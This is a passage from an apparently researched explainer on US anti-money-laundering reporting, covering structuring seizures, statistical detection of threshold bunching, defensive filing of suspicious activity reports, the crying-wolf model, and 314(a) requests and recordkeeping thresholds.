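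Agents usually worked from bank records. The auditors could examine the grounds for seizure in 235 cases, and found evidence in only six that agents had interviewed the owner first. Agents generally spoke to owners after taking the money, often on the same day. In 110 of 229 interviews, they told the owner about the seizure only at the end, and they explained the right to remain silent in only five. TIGTA accepted that an early interview might let an owner move the money, but pointed out that without one, the judge who signed the warrant had not heard the owner's explanation.

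Very few owners contested the seizures, and only one of the 301 took her case to judgment. She won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In at least 37 cases the settlement involved an understanding that the government would not prosecute, which gave owners a strong reason to give up part of their money. TIGTA also noted that some federal prosecutors' offices had encouraged quick seizures followed by a negotiated settlement. State and local agencies that helped could claim up to 80% of the proceeds, and they received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million the government kept from structuring seizures made between 2012 and 2015.

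In October 2014, the month the *New York Times* reported on the seizures, the IRS changed its policy so that it would no longer pursue money from legal sources for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil structuring seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they fell to 22 in 2015. The agency later wrote to about 1,860 people explaining how to ask for their money back, and had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit.

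Richard Weber, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, maintained that his agents had never broken the law. In a reply quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, he wrote that the Bank Secrecy Act does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. He was right about the statute, but TIGTA's complaint was that the seizure programme had mostly not served the purpose stated in the agency's own manual, which was to disrupt criminal enterprises.

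An agency can withdraw a policy that it adopted on its own. Money Laundering News (2017) reported that, days after the audit, members of both parties reintroduced the RESPECT Act, a bill to restrict IRS seizures where there was no underlying crime. Congress enacted the restriction in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner structured it to conceal another crime, and owners can ask for a prompt hearing. The restriction applies only to the IRS and did not change the offence itself, so a shopkeeper who splits lawful takings to avoid a CTR still commits a felony.

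### What launderers do instead

Prosecutors now seem to win few convictions for structuring. TRAC, a research organisation that compiles federal enforcement records, lists four convictions under section 5324 for fiscal year 2026. The count covers only part of the year and may omit cases in which structuring was a secondary charge.

A low number could mean that the ban deters people, that prosecutors have lost interest, or that serious launderers don't need to structure. There is good reason to suspect the last. The 2024 conference paper describes commingling, which means mixing criminal cash with the revenue of a cash-heavy business, such as a restaurant or a concert venue. A drug dealer who owns a restaurant can add $4,000 to a weekend's takings of $8,000, deposit $12,000 and let the bank file its CTR. The report is accurate except about where the money came from, and it looks like millions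 of others about honest restaurants. The ban on structuring doesn't cover this method, because nobody has avoided a report.

This suggests that the ban on splitting mainly affects people without a suitable business, including amateurs and people whose only offence is avoiding the form. The ban is probably most useful indirectly. Because splitting is itself a crime, a bank that sees it has something definite to report, and an investigator can act without first proving where the money came from. The seizures of shopkeepers' accounts depended on the same feature of the law.

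No one knows whether the ban has reduced laundering. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, points out that there is no credible estimate of total laundering to compare even a good count of prosecutions with. Researchers have had more success with the narrower question of whether people change the size of their transactions to stay under a threshold.

### Measuring what stays below the threshold

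Bunching is economists' term for a cluster of values on the favourable side of a threshold. Tax researchers have found it in incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins, especially among self-employed people, who have more control over the income they report. Companies also keep their stock market value below levels that bring closer regulation. Both groups save money by staying under the threshold. A bank customer saves nothing directly by avoiding a CTR, because the bank fills it in and pays for it, so the tax findings don't show how common bunching is among cash deposits.

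Jensen and his co-authors adapted the tax researchers' method to bank transactions. They sort transactions by size into narrow bands, with the edge of one band exactly at the threshold. They fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold and use it to predict how many transactions would fall near it if nobody were avoiding it. The measure of manipulation, which they write as ζ, is

ζ = (observed − predicted, summed over the bands just below) + (predicted − observed, summed over the bands just above).

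Suppose the curve predicts 3.4% of all transactions in the band just below the threshold and 3.0% in the band just above, and the bank's records show 3.9% and 2.8%. Then ζ is the excess of 0.5 below the threshold plus the shortfall of 0.2 above it, or 0.7% of all transactions. To check that this result isn't due to chance, the researchers recalculate ζ on 10,000 random resamplings of the data and treat it as evidence only if at least 95% of the results are above zero.

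They first tried the method on artificial data in which they had split some of the transactions themselves. With 250,000 transactions, it detected splitting in two of three versions of the test even when only 0.1% of them were split. With 50,000, it missed splitting at that level but detected it at 0.5%. The method therefore needs a lot of data. It can also only find people who stay close to the threshold, so it would miss someone who pays in $3,000 at a time.

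The researchers then applied it to real transactions at Spar Nord, a Danish bank where one of them worked, and found no sign of splitting. The distribution of transaction sizes also stayed the same when the bank changed its threshold. But these were the bank's secret thresholds for alerting its own staff, not a public reporting threshold. The result suggests that customers didn't know them, and doesn't show what customers would have done if they had.

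Nershi studied a threshold that customers knew about. The Financial Action Task Force recommended in 2019 that cryptocurrency exchanges check the identity of customers who trade at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries adopted that threshold, others required checks on every customer, and others had not yet acted. Nershi collected 150 million trades between cryptocurrency and ordinary money, from 66 exchanges in 12 countries over two months of 2020, and compared the three groups of countries.

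Trades clustered just below the threshold on exchanges in countries that used it, but not on exchanges that had to check everybody or on those in Task Force member countries that had not yet brought in the rules. When the British Virgin Islands introduced the threshold, the share of trades $50 and $10 below it rose on exchanges there, for both Bitcoin and Ethereum, but not on unregulated exchanges. Nershi also tested other amounts and found no similar clusters on the Virgin Islands exchanges, so a general preference for particular numbers probably does not explain the pattern.

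This is strong evidence that people respond to a public threshold, even when the check it triggers is free, needs only basic documents and has to be done only once. The bunching persisted even though the rules also required exchanges to watch for laundering risks. Exchanges had evidence of avoidance in their own trading records and, on Nershi's reading, did not deal with it adequately. However, the threshold triggered identity checks rather than reports to a government, and cryptocurrency traders may care more about privacy than bank customers do.

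The same test is harder to run on the $10,000 cash threshold because banks rarely share transaction records with researchers, whereas cryptocurrency exchanges publish their trades. The government's CTR database is no substitute, because the test needs transactions from both sides of the threshold and the database normally holds only those above it.

### What a run of $9,000 deposits proves

Even clear bunching just below a threshold doesn't show which people are avoiding it. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000 in a month, and a smooth curve predicts 700. Depositors probably adjusted about 300 of the amounts to stay below the threshold, but the totals don't show which ones. An investigator who picked a deposit at random would choose an unadjusted one about 70% of the time.

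A repeated pattern in one account is better evidence. TIGTA could examine the grounds for seizure in 235 cases. Agents listed cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 89% of these cases and transactions on consecutive days in 86%. But 29% of the files also included transactions above $10,000, which is odd for someone determined to avoid a CTR. In 37%, the bank had filed a CTR because the customer had split the cash within a single day and the bank had added up the amounts. Customers generally don't know when this has happened.

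The law requires intent, and in 141 of 229 interviews (62%) the owner both knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted to keeping below the limit on purpose. In the other 38%, agents had seized money without obtaining both admissions. Some of those owners may have lied, but others gave explanations that the auditors considered reasonable, such as an insurance policy that restricted how much cash they could move at once. According to the files, agents had considered or checked such an explanation in only 11 of 54 cases.

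These were also people whom agents had selected because their deposits looked especially suspicious, so the share who intend to avoid a report is presumably much lower among all customers who sometimes deposit $9,500. An admission shows only that the owner meant to avoid the form, and most of the owners who made one were, as far as the auditors could tell, depositing lawful money.

The best evidence about a particular customer's purpose comes from bank staff. In 93 of the 235 files, agents had interviewed staff, who might remember that a customer had asked for some cash back on hearing that the total was over $10,000, or had cancelled the transaction on seeing the form. Ratzlaf did the same at several banks. Transaction data don't include deposits that customers decided not to make, so this evidence exists only if a teller notices and remembers.

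## Why do firms file so many suspicious activity reports?

A teller who sees a customer cancel a deposit after hearing about the currency transaction report has good reason to suspect structuring, and the bank will normally have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Many of the cases banks report are less clear-cut. Firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, and not every report identified a criminal. The number of filings depends on how broadly the law defines suspicion and on what happens to a firm that guesses wrong.

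### What counts as suspicious

Under the eCFR's rule for banks, a transaction of at least $5,000 calls for a SAR if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise money that does.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's rules, for example by structuring.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or isn't the sort that this customer would normally make, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

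The last ground is by far the widest, because the bank doesn't need to have a particular crime in mind. If a retired teacher living on a pension receives $40,000 from a company abroad, and the bank can't find a reasonable explanation, it has to report her. The words "has reason to suspect" widen the test further, to cover a bank whose staff suspected nothing but had facts that should have made them suspicious.

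The minimum for most money services businesses is $2,000, according to the eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*. Banks must also report crimes such as fraud under their own regulators' rules. These rules are summarised in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* by the FFIEC, the council through which federal banking regulators agree on how to inspect banks. The minimum for these crimes is $5,000 if the bank can name a suspect and $25,000 if it can't, and there is no minimum if the suspect works for the bank. These minimums affect the number of reports less than the CTR threshold does. FinCEN estimated that doubling both thresholds would have cut banks' CTRs for 2018 by 65% but their SARs by only 21%, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering*.

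### From an alert to a report

Large banks typically run software that compares each transaction on every account with fixed rules, the customer's own history or similar customers. The FFIEC gives examples of simple filters, including one that lists cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000 and another that picks out $3,000 transactions that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. The first filter would flag the shop's three $9,000 deposits whatever the reason for them.

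An analyst then checks the alert against what the bank knows about the customer, and may search the news for the customer's name. The analyst doesn't have to establish that a crime occurred, which is law enforcement's job. A senior employee or a committee decides whether to file. If they decide to file, someone writes the narrative, a free-text account of what the customer did and why it looked suspicious. No other part of the form summarises the suspicion, so a vague narrative can make the report useless.

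Analysts dismiss most alerts. *Getting to Effectiveness* reports a 2018 survey of 19 large American banks by the Bank Policy Institute, their lobbying group. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. They employed more than 14,000 people in anti-money-laundering work.

A bank faces very different consequences for filing a needless SAR than for failing to file a warranted one. If an analyst files a SAR on an honest shop, the bank may not tell the shop, and it must refuse to produce the SAR even under a subpoena from a private lawsuit, so the shop can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about. If the shop did find out, it couldn't recover damages, because federal law protects the bank from liability even for voluntary reports on sums below the reporting minimum. Regulators don't object to needless filing either. Baer wrote in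 *Testimony of Greg Baer*, a statement of the banking industry's case to the Senate in 2018, that there appeared to be no case of a bank being punished for it.

Congress had good reasons for both protections. A launderer who learned of a report could move the money, and a bank that feared lawsuits would not file. But together the protections stop customers, who have the most reason to object to a bad report, from challenging it. The FFIEC expects banks to have criteria for closing accounts after repeated SARs, so a shop can lose its account over mistaken reports and never learn why.

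If the analyst dismisses an alert about a real launderer and investigators later find the laundering, examiners can ask why the bank didn't file a report, and the penalties can be very large. Citations for lesser violations are common. GAO reported in 2020 that regulators had cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for Bank Secrecy Act violations in each year from 2015 to 2018, although few of the violations were serious.

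The FFIEC's manual calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and says examiners shouldn't criticise a bank for a missed SAR if it followed a sound process, unless the failure was significant or in bad faith. But a compliance officer can't be sure that an examiner will excuse a missed SAR, and filing removes that doubt. Baer argued that compliance officers also want high numbers of alerts and SARs because the totals "demonstrate a quantifiable culture of compliance".

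### In the Netherlands, the state decides what is suspicious

Dutch firms report transactions that are "unusual", and the government's financial intelligence unit, FIU-Nederland, decides which of them are suspicious. According to FIU-Nederland's *Annual report 2025* (2026), its staff analyse the reports and declare a transaction suspicious if they find enough to interest investigators or a clear link to money laundering, the crime behind it or terrorist financing. They then put the suspicious transactions into case files for the police and the intelligence services.

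A firm can classify a transaction as unusual on objective or subjective grounds. Objective indicators are fixed criteria, such as an amount, and work like a threshold trigger. The subjective indicator depends on the firm's judgement, as an American SAR does, and accounted for 40% of reports in 2025. The figures below come from the report's Dutch edition, FIU-Nederland's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), and from FIU-Nederland's *Annual review 2024*.

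| Year | Unusual transactions reported | Declared suspicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 2 million | 180,578 | Under 9% |
| 2024 | Almost 3.5 million | 118,408 | About 3.4% |
| 2025 | 3,055,362 | 92,043 | 3.0% |

Reports rose sharply in 2024, while the number that the unit declared suspicious fell by a third. The extra reports may have been poor and got in the way of the good ones, but a change in the unit's staffing or priorities could also explain the fall. In 2025 payment service providers sent 1.39 million reports, more than twice as many as banks, and in 51% of all reported transactions neither the sender nor the recipient had a link to the Netherlands. Presumably many of these payment companies have a Dutch licence and customers all over Europe.

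The Dutch arrangement spares firms from having to accuse anyone and lets the public see what share of reports officials thought worth passing on. The United States has no such figure because no agency there sorts SARs into good and bad. The drawback is that the Dutch state has to analyse the reports itself, and its label is only a first judgement. Some of the 92,043 transactions will prove innocent, and the other three million may include some that are illicit.

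### A model of crying wolf

Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, argued that fines can push banks into the position of the boy in the fable, who raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when the wolf does. His model has one transaction, one bank and a government.

1. The transaction is either laundering or legitimate. The probability that it is laundering, α, is less than one half.
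2. The bank can spend an amount *m* on monitoring. If it does, it gets a high or a low signal, which is right with probability δ. A bank that doesn't monitor can't report.
3. The bank files a report, at cost *c*, or stays silent.
4. The government knows whether the bank filed, but not which signal it got, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine, *F*. A needless report costs the bank nothing beyond *c*.

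Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and gets a signal about each one that is right 80% of the time. The signal is high for 80 of the laundering transactions and 180 of the 900 legitimate ones, so 80 of the 260 high-signal transactions, or 31%, are laundering. Of the 740 low-signal transactions, 20 are laundering, or 2.7%.

Suppose a report costs $100 to file, and the government uncovers 5% of the laundering that banks don't report. With a fine of $50,000, the expected cost of not reporting a high-signal transaction is 31% × 5% × $50,000, or about $770, so the bank files. For a low-signal transaction it is about $68, which is less than the $100 filing cost, so the bank doesn't file. Because the bank now reports only high-signal transactions, the government learns something useful from each report.

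If lawmakers raise the fine to $200,000, silence about a low-signal transaction costs the bank about $270 on average. Filing costs $100, so the bank reports that transaction too, and every other one. In general, the bank reports everything once

β₀ × I₀ × F > c,

where β₀ is the chance that a low-signal transaction is laundering and I₀ is the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering. With these numbers the bank switches at a fine of $74,000.

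Once the bank reports all 1,000 transactions, its reports no longer help the government identify laundering. The chance that a reported transaction is laundering is 10%, the same as before anyone looked. In the model, the government investigates a transaction in proportion to the chance that it is laundering. It uncovers about 47 of the 100 laundering transactions when the bank is selective, but fewer than 19 when the bank reports everything, partly because no single transaction then seems worth much effort.

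Fines can also be too low. If monitoring costs $50 per transaction, a bank facing a fine below $19,000 does better not to monitor. The government then receives no reports and learns as little as it would if banks reported every transaction. Successful prosecutions therefore first rise and then fall as the fine increases, a pattern that Takáts called the "information Laffer curve".

Takáts concluded that when money laundering does more harm, the government should investigate harder but lower the fine for failing to report. A bank's incentive to report depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery, so raising both is likely to push banks into reporting everything. He thought the PATRIOT Act might have made this mistake.

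Takáts proposed three remedies. Regulators could reduce fines, or guarantee a period without fines to banks with good reporting records. They could also charge a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative, and that harm doesn't fall on the bank that files it. In the example, a fee of $200 would raise the cost of filing to $300 and the switching point to $222,000. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee works by discouraging weak reports and doesn't need to raise revenue.

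The model depends heavily on the assumption that a short report can't convey how suspicious the bank is. A SAR includes a narrative, where a bank could in principle say how seriously it takes the report, but this helps only if someone reads it. A fee might also discourage firms, especially small ones, from filing well-founded reports. Takáts offered his remedies as suggestions for debate because the evidence was limited.

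### Why most reports concern innocent people

Even a bank with no fear of fines would report mostly honest customers, because launderers are rare. The formula for precision, the share of reports that concern real wrongdoing, is

precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

where *p* is the share of customers who launder money, *s* is the share of launderers the bank reports and *f* is the share of honest customers it reports by mistake.

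Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are launderers. It reports 60% of the launderers and 2% of everyone else. It files 600 correct reports and 19,980 mistaken ones, about 20,600 in all, so its precision is 2.9%. The table compares this bank with others that have the same customers.

| Launderers caught | False alarms | Correct reports | Mistaken reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
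| 60% | 2% | 600 | 19,980 | 2.9% |
| 100% | 2% | 1,000 | 19,980 | 4.8% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 600 | 1,998 | 23% |
| 70% | 5% | 700 | 49,950 | 1.4% |

Catching every launderer would barely improve precision, the share of reports that concern actual launderers, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth of their current number would improve it eightfold. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a bank files defensively, because a conscientious bank can easily have a precision of 3%.

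Defensive filing looks more like a move from the top row to the bottom one. The bank files about 30,000 more reports and catches 100 more launderers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much staff time a report takes, and estimates differ by a factor of ten. FinCEN estimates 1.98 hours per SAR, while a Bank Policy Institute survey found 21.41, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The gap probably reflects how much of the investigation each estimate includes. On these figures, the bank's staff would spend between about 600 and 6,400 hours for each additional launderer, not counting the time officials spend reading the reports.

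### Is defensive filing behind the growth?

The 4.8 million SARs filed in 2025 are more than 20 times the number of reports of suspicious transactions that banks made in 1995, the last full year before the SAR. That year, banks marked about 150,000 CTRs as suspicious and sent in an estimated 40,000 to 60,000 criminal referral forms, according to FinCEN's *1st Review of the Suspicious Activity Reporting System (SARS)*. Many transactions appeared on both.

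Takáts compared this growth with enforcement. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs filed by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Yet federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN warned in 2005 that firms seemed increasingly convinced that filing more reports was the way to stay out of trouble, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

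These trends fit the model but don't test it well. The attacks of September 2001 changed what banks and investigators were looking for, and prosecutors may have had less time for ordinary laundering. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure with confidence, stayed roughly constant. Penalties have since grown much larger. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in three cases, including one against TD Bank.

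Much of the growth has other causes. The law now requires SARs from casinos, securities dealers, insurers and many others. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts 4.1 million SARs for the calendar year, only 2.2 million of them from banks and credit unions. (This total is well below FinCEN's for the fiscal year, so the two probably count some filings differently.) Repeat reports also add to the total, since one customer can lead to several SARs a year. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that a bank report again at least every 90 days if a customer's suspicious activity continued, and many banks came to treat this as a duty.

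Some SARs don't express any suspicion, but banks file them because FinCEN expects them to, which adds to the total. Cannabis is illegal under federal law but legal in many states, and since 2014 FinCEN has expected banks to file SARs on cannabis businesses even where the state licenses them. Roughly 80% of these reports merely record that the customer is in the cannabis trade, according to *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), an article in the trade publication The Marijuana Herald.

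The banks' own survey suggests that investigators ignore most SARs. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, as did an average of 0.44% of CTRs. The 19 banks rated about 2.36 million customers high-risk. They filed SARs on a median of roughly 6% of these customers, and law enforcement inquired into 0.3%.

The Bank Policy Institute wants lighter rules, so its choice of measure needs scrutiny. An investigator who learns what they need from a SAR has no reason to contact the bank, so counting inquiries misses some of the SARs that were useful. The 4% figure is also close to the precision that the formula gives for a conscientious bank, although an inquiry isn't proof of a crime. The survey is good evidence that most SARs lead nowhere, but it doesn't show how many a bank filed out of fear.

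Better evidence on that question comes from Italy. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential data from the Bank of Italy and the country's financial intelligence unit. They compared the change in filings at banks that inspectors had visited with the change at other banks over the same period, which removes trends that affected every bank. Inspected banks later filed more reports, especially if the authorities took action after the visit. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

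This finding weakens the claim that pressure produces only noise. It doesn't refute Takáts, whose model predicts better reporting when pressure rises from a low level, because pressure on the Italian banks may have been low enough for an increase to help. An inspection is also a milder threat than a billion-dollar penalty. In Italy, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) still call crying wolf "a crucial shortcoming" that any anti-laundering system has to address.

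Reports of child sexual abuse images suggest that volumes can also be high because firms choose to search for material to report. US law requires online platforms to report apparent abuse images they know about to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Platforms don't have to search for the images, and the law punishes only a knowing failure to report. A platform could therefore stop searching, and have less to report, without risking a fine, whereas a bank that stopped looking for suspicious activity would be breaking the law. Yet the centre received about 36 million reports in 2023, because large platforms choose to scan uploads with software that recognises known images.

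Easy detection by software probably explains most of those reports, which fear of punishment can't. Banks also rely on software, so easy detection may account for part of the growth in SARs. The CyberTipline's total then fell to about 20.5 million in 2024, partly because platforms had begun to combine reports about the same viral image. A change in how firms file can evidently move the total by millions even if the number of crimes stays the same.

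### Can an unused report become useful later?

Law enforcement agencies argue that unused SARs, like unused CTRs, may matter years later. Government users searched FinCEN's data about 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025.

This reply also shows a limit of the crying-wolf model, in which the government uses reports to choose whom to investigate. Having many pointless reports on other people in a database does little harm to an investigator who searches it for a name they already have. Excess filing does much more harm to a team that reads new SARs to find leads. However investigators use the data, it also costs banks money and reduces the privacy of the people they name.

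SARs supply leads far more often than CTRs, so a firm's judgement clearly adds something that a fixed amount can't. SARs started 89.3% of the IRS Criminal Investigation cases that began with a firm's report in fiscal year 2025, according to IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). That is about one in ten of all the agency's new cases, compared with one in a hundred for CTRs. Because firms file more than four times as many CTRs, an individual SAR was roughly 40 times as likely to start a case there.

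The FBI figures are lower. FinCEN lists about 20,100 SARs on the subjects of five FBI programmes in the same year. That is about 0.4% of the SARs firms filed, though still about five times the share for CTRs. The FBI also arrested 5,957 people whose names were linked to a report of some kind, but FinCEN doesn't say how many of the reports helped.

Agencies often cite a higher number. In 79.7% of the investigations that the IRS branch opened, the main subject already had a SAR linked to their name. This is weak evidence that the SARs helped, because an investigation can also prompt a SAR. The FFIEC says a bank that receives a grand jury subpoena should review the customer's account and then decide whether to file. Law enforcement discourages banks from mentioning the subpoena in the SAR, so a later reader may not be able to tell whether the SAR or the investigation came first.

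FinCEN's survey of its own users is even weaker evidence. About 1,400 people replied, and 91% of those who search the data called it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN notes that the response rate was below 80% and that it hadn't checked whether non-respondents held different views. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting system on privacy grounds, fairly objects that people who receive free information will always say they value it. GAO concluded in 2024 that federal agencies needed a consistent way to track the results of their work against illicit finance. Without one, officials can count searches and arrests but can't say how many cases would have failed without SARs.

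### What FinCEN has changed, and what it proposes

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators answered four questions about SARs (FinCEN, 2025). Transactions near $10,000 don't by themselves require a SAR. A bank doesn't have to separately review a customer after filing to see whether the activity has continued. A bank that still chooses to follow the 90-day guidance can use FinCEN's timetable. A bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file, and if it chooses to, a short statement will usually do.

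The last answer is the most relevant to defensive filing. If an analyst has to write a page to justify not filing, filing the SAR may take hardly more effort and carries no risk. The FFIEC's manual still tells banks to document these decisions, but it carries a notice that examiners should follow the newer answers until the FFIEC updates the text. FinCEN said it wanted firms to stop spending resources on work that gives investigators nothing they need. But the answers only clarify existing law, and a bank that has reason to suspect the shop's three $9,000 deposits must still report them. The fiscal year 2025 figures can't show any effect, because that year ended nine days before the answers came out.

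In April 2026 FinCEN went further and proposed a new rule on anti-money-laundering programmes, which are the policies, staff and systems a firm uses to look for suspicious activity. The FinCEN (2026) proposal covers banks, casinos, money services businesses and eight other kinds of firm. It replaces a July 2024 proposal that would have required every firm to base its programme on a documented risk assessment and have its board approve the programme.

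Under the new proposal, examiners would treat a badly designed programme differently from a well-designed one that staff carried out badly. Examiners could not replace a firm's reasonable decisions about risk with their own. Federal banking regulators would also have to notify and consult FinCEN about significant supervisory actions, according to FinCEN's summary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in the announcement that Washington had asked firms "to measure success by the volume of paperwork".

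In terms of Takáts's model, the proposal lowers the expected penalty for honestly missing suspicious activity but leaves the cost of filing unchanged. FinCEN's summary includes nothing like a reporting fee, and a needless SAR would still take only staff time. The Justice Department tried something similar in the mid-2000s, when it centralised decisions on whether to prosecute banks under the Bank Secrecy Act after a prosecution of AmSouth Bank alarmed other banks. Annual filings have since grown several-fold, so if that change restrained defensive filing, other pressures outweighed it.

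Lower penalties for failing to report also carry a risk, because they make it more attractive for firms to save money by monitoring too little. The comment period on the proposed rule closed on 9 June 2026. House Republicans urged FinCEN that month to finalise the rule, but it was still a proposal when FinCEN's director testified in July.

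## What can a regulator learn if firms answer only when asked?

Firms send FinCEN more than 26 million currency transaction reports and suspicious activity reports a year, mostly about people whom no investigator is looking for. Under a request trigger, firms don't report most of these people, but the official has to know whom to ask about, and the firm has to have kept a useful record.

### Asking every bank at once

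Suppose the detective in the money-laundering case wants to know where else the shop's owner keeps money. Subpoenas won't help much, because the detective doesn't know which banks to send them to. A section 314(a) request goes to thousands of institutions at the same time.

Under the eCFR's rule, the detective's agency must first give a bank enough identifiers, such as a date of birth or a Social Security number, to distinguish the owner from other people with the same name. The agency's certification must concern money laundering or terrorism, so a tax case without laundering doesn't qualify. FinCEN accepts requests from federal, state and local agencies and from agencies in the European Union, and it can make its own requests.

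Each institution then looks for the owner's accounts and for certain transactions from the past six months. These must have taken place outside an account, because the eCFR's definitions exclude "any transaction conducted through an account". A cashier's cheque that the owner bought with cash at a bank where they had no account would count. The rule would require the bank to give FinCEN the transaction's date and type, but not its amount.

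A 314(a) search would have worked well on somebody like Ratzlaf, the gambler who bought cheques at one bank after another. It could have revealed all the purchases to one investigator, but only if the investigator already suspected him and asked within six months.

Requests also reduce privacy, since FinCEN has to tell thousands of firms whom the police suspect. A firm may not reveal the request to the customer or use the name for unrelated purposes, but it may use the name to decide whether to open or keep an account. A cautious bank might turn the suspect away, though the rule doesn't require it to, and an innocent suspect would have no way to find out why.

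### FinCEN's own figures

In fiscal year 2025 FinCEN processed 1,065 requests from 114 agencies about 6,883 people and organisations. All but 58 concerned money laundering rather than terrorism. The 13,887 institutions in the programme sent 64,259 positive responses, according to FinCEN's review of the year.

If every institution searched for every subject, they made about 96 million comparisons and found a match in roughly one of every 1,500. The average subject produced about nine positive responses, but did not necessarily use nine banks, because FinCEN doesn't say whether two accounts at one bank count once or twice, or how many responses turned out to concern a different person with a similar name.

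Agencies are using the programme much more than before. FinCEN had processed 8,125 requests by 2 September 2025, an average of fewer than 400 a year since late 2002. The total reached 9,091 by 23 June 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026), so FinCEN processed requests at a rate of about 1,200 a year between those dates. Even so, a bank has to check only about 260 new names every two weeks, and the institutions together return one positive response for about every 400 CTRs and SARs that firms file.

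FinCEN publishes much less about results. Its review gives the number of FBI arrests linked to CTRs and SARs, but no arrest or conviction figures for 314(a) requests. The closest figure comes from its annual awards for cases that made good use of bank data. Agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions in 2025, and 14 had used 314(a). Because agencies choose which successful cases to nominate, this count shows that requests sometimes help in important cases, but not how often they do.

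These figures all come from FinCEN, which runs the programme and publishes them only as totals. Outsiders can't check how many requests found an account that investigators didn't already know about, though finding such accounts is the programme's main purpose. FinCEN itself can't tell whether an institution that doesn't reply 
searched and found nothing or never searched, because institutions reply only when they find a match.

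### Someone has to supply the name

An agency using section 314(a) has to name a particular person or organisation, so it can't ask for every customer who deposited $9,000 on three consecutive days. If the shop's owner keeps the money in the account of a cousin, or of a company the detective hasn't heard of, a search for the owner's name will probably miss it.

If a legislature allowed broader requests, officials could find people they didn't already suspect. But a request for everyone who fits a pattern is a temporary reporting rule. Firms would have to report every shop with $9,000 takings, for example, and most of the replies would concern honest people for the same reason that most SARs do. Officials can keep requests precise only if they already know a good deal.

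The other two triggers supply some of that knowledge. A SAR can give an agency the evidence it needs to certify a suspect, and the 314(a) search can then find that suspect's other accounts. FinCEN doesn't publish how many of the names searched came from reports, so the programme's results can't show how well requests would work in a country without reports.

Banks can also ask one another, because Section 314(b) of the same Act lets institutions registered with FinCEN share information about possible laundering or terrorism. This helps when a customer spreads $27,000 across three banks, but at least one of them has to become suspicious first. More than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal year 2025, and about 65,500 SARs that year, 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing. A bank that learns of a suspect from FinCEN may discuss that person with other registered banks, as long as it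 doesn't reveal that FinCEN asked.

### A threshold for what firms keep

A request also fails if the firm has no record to search. The 314(a) rule covers a transfer of money only if the law required the firm to record it or the firm kept an electronic record anyway. Much of what a regulator can learn from a request therefore depends on separate record-keeping rules.

In January 1995 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve Board issued the Recordkeeping Rule, which requires banks and other financial firms to collect and keep information on transfers of $3,000 or more. A companion rule, the Travel Rule, requires them to pass some of that information to the next firm that handles the payment. Firms must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government, but a transfer of $3,000 or more does not by itself trigger a report. The firm keeps the record in case an official asks for it. A law could apply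 the same arrangement to other businesses, including those that rent out computing power.

The amount therefore affects what an investigator can find later. Suppose the shop's owner hands a money transmitter $2,900 in cash to send abroad. The Recordkeeping Rule doesn't require the transmitter to record who sent it. Unless the transmitter does so for its own reasons, a 314(a) request three months later will find nothing.

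In October 2020 FinCEN and the Board proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States. FinCEN's reason was that criminals were increasingly moving money in smaller amounts. Under the lower threshold, the owner's $2,900 would have left a record. ICBA's *Proposal Would Expand BSA Recordkeeping* (2020), a notice from a trade association of small banks, explains that the threshold for domestic transfers would have stayed at $3,000 and that the proposal clarified that both rules apply to cryptocurrency.

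The agencies withdrew the proposal on 6 November 2026. They said that more than five years had passed, the cryptocurrency industry had changed and further public comment would be useful, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026). They withdrew only the proposed change to the Travel Rule, and the $3,000 threshold still applies. The article wrongly says that they rescinded the rule itself.

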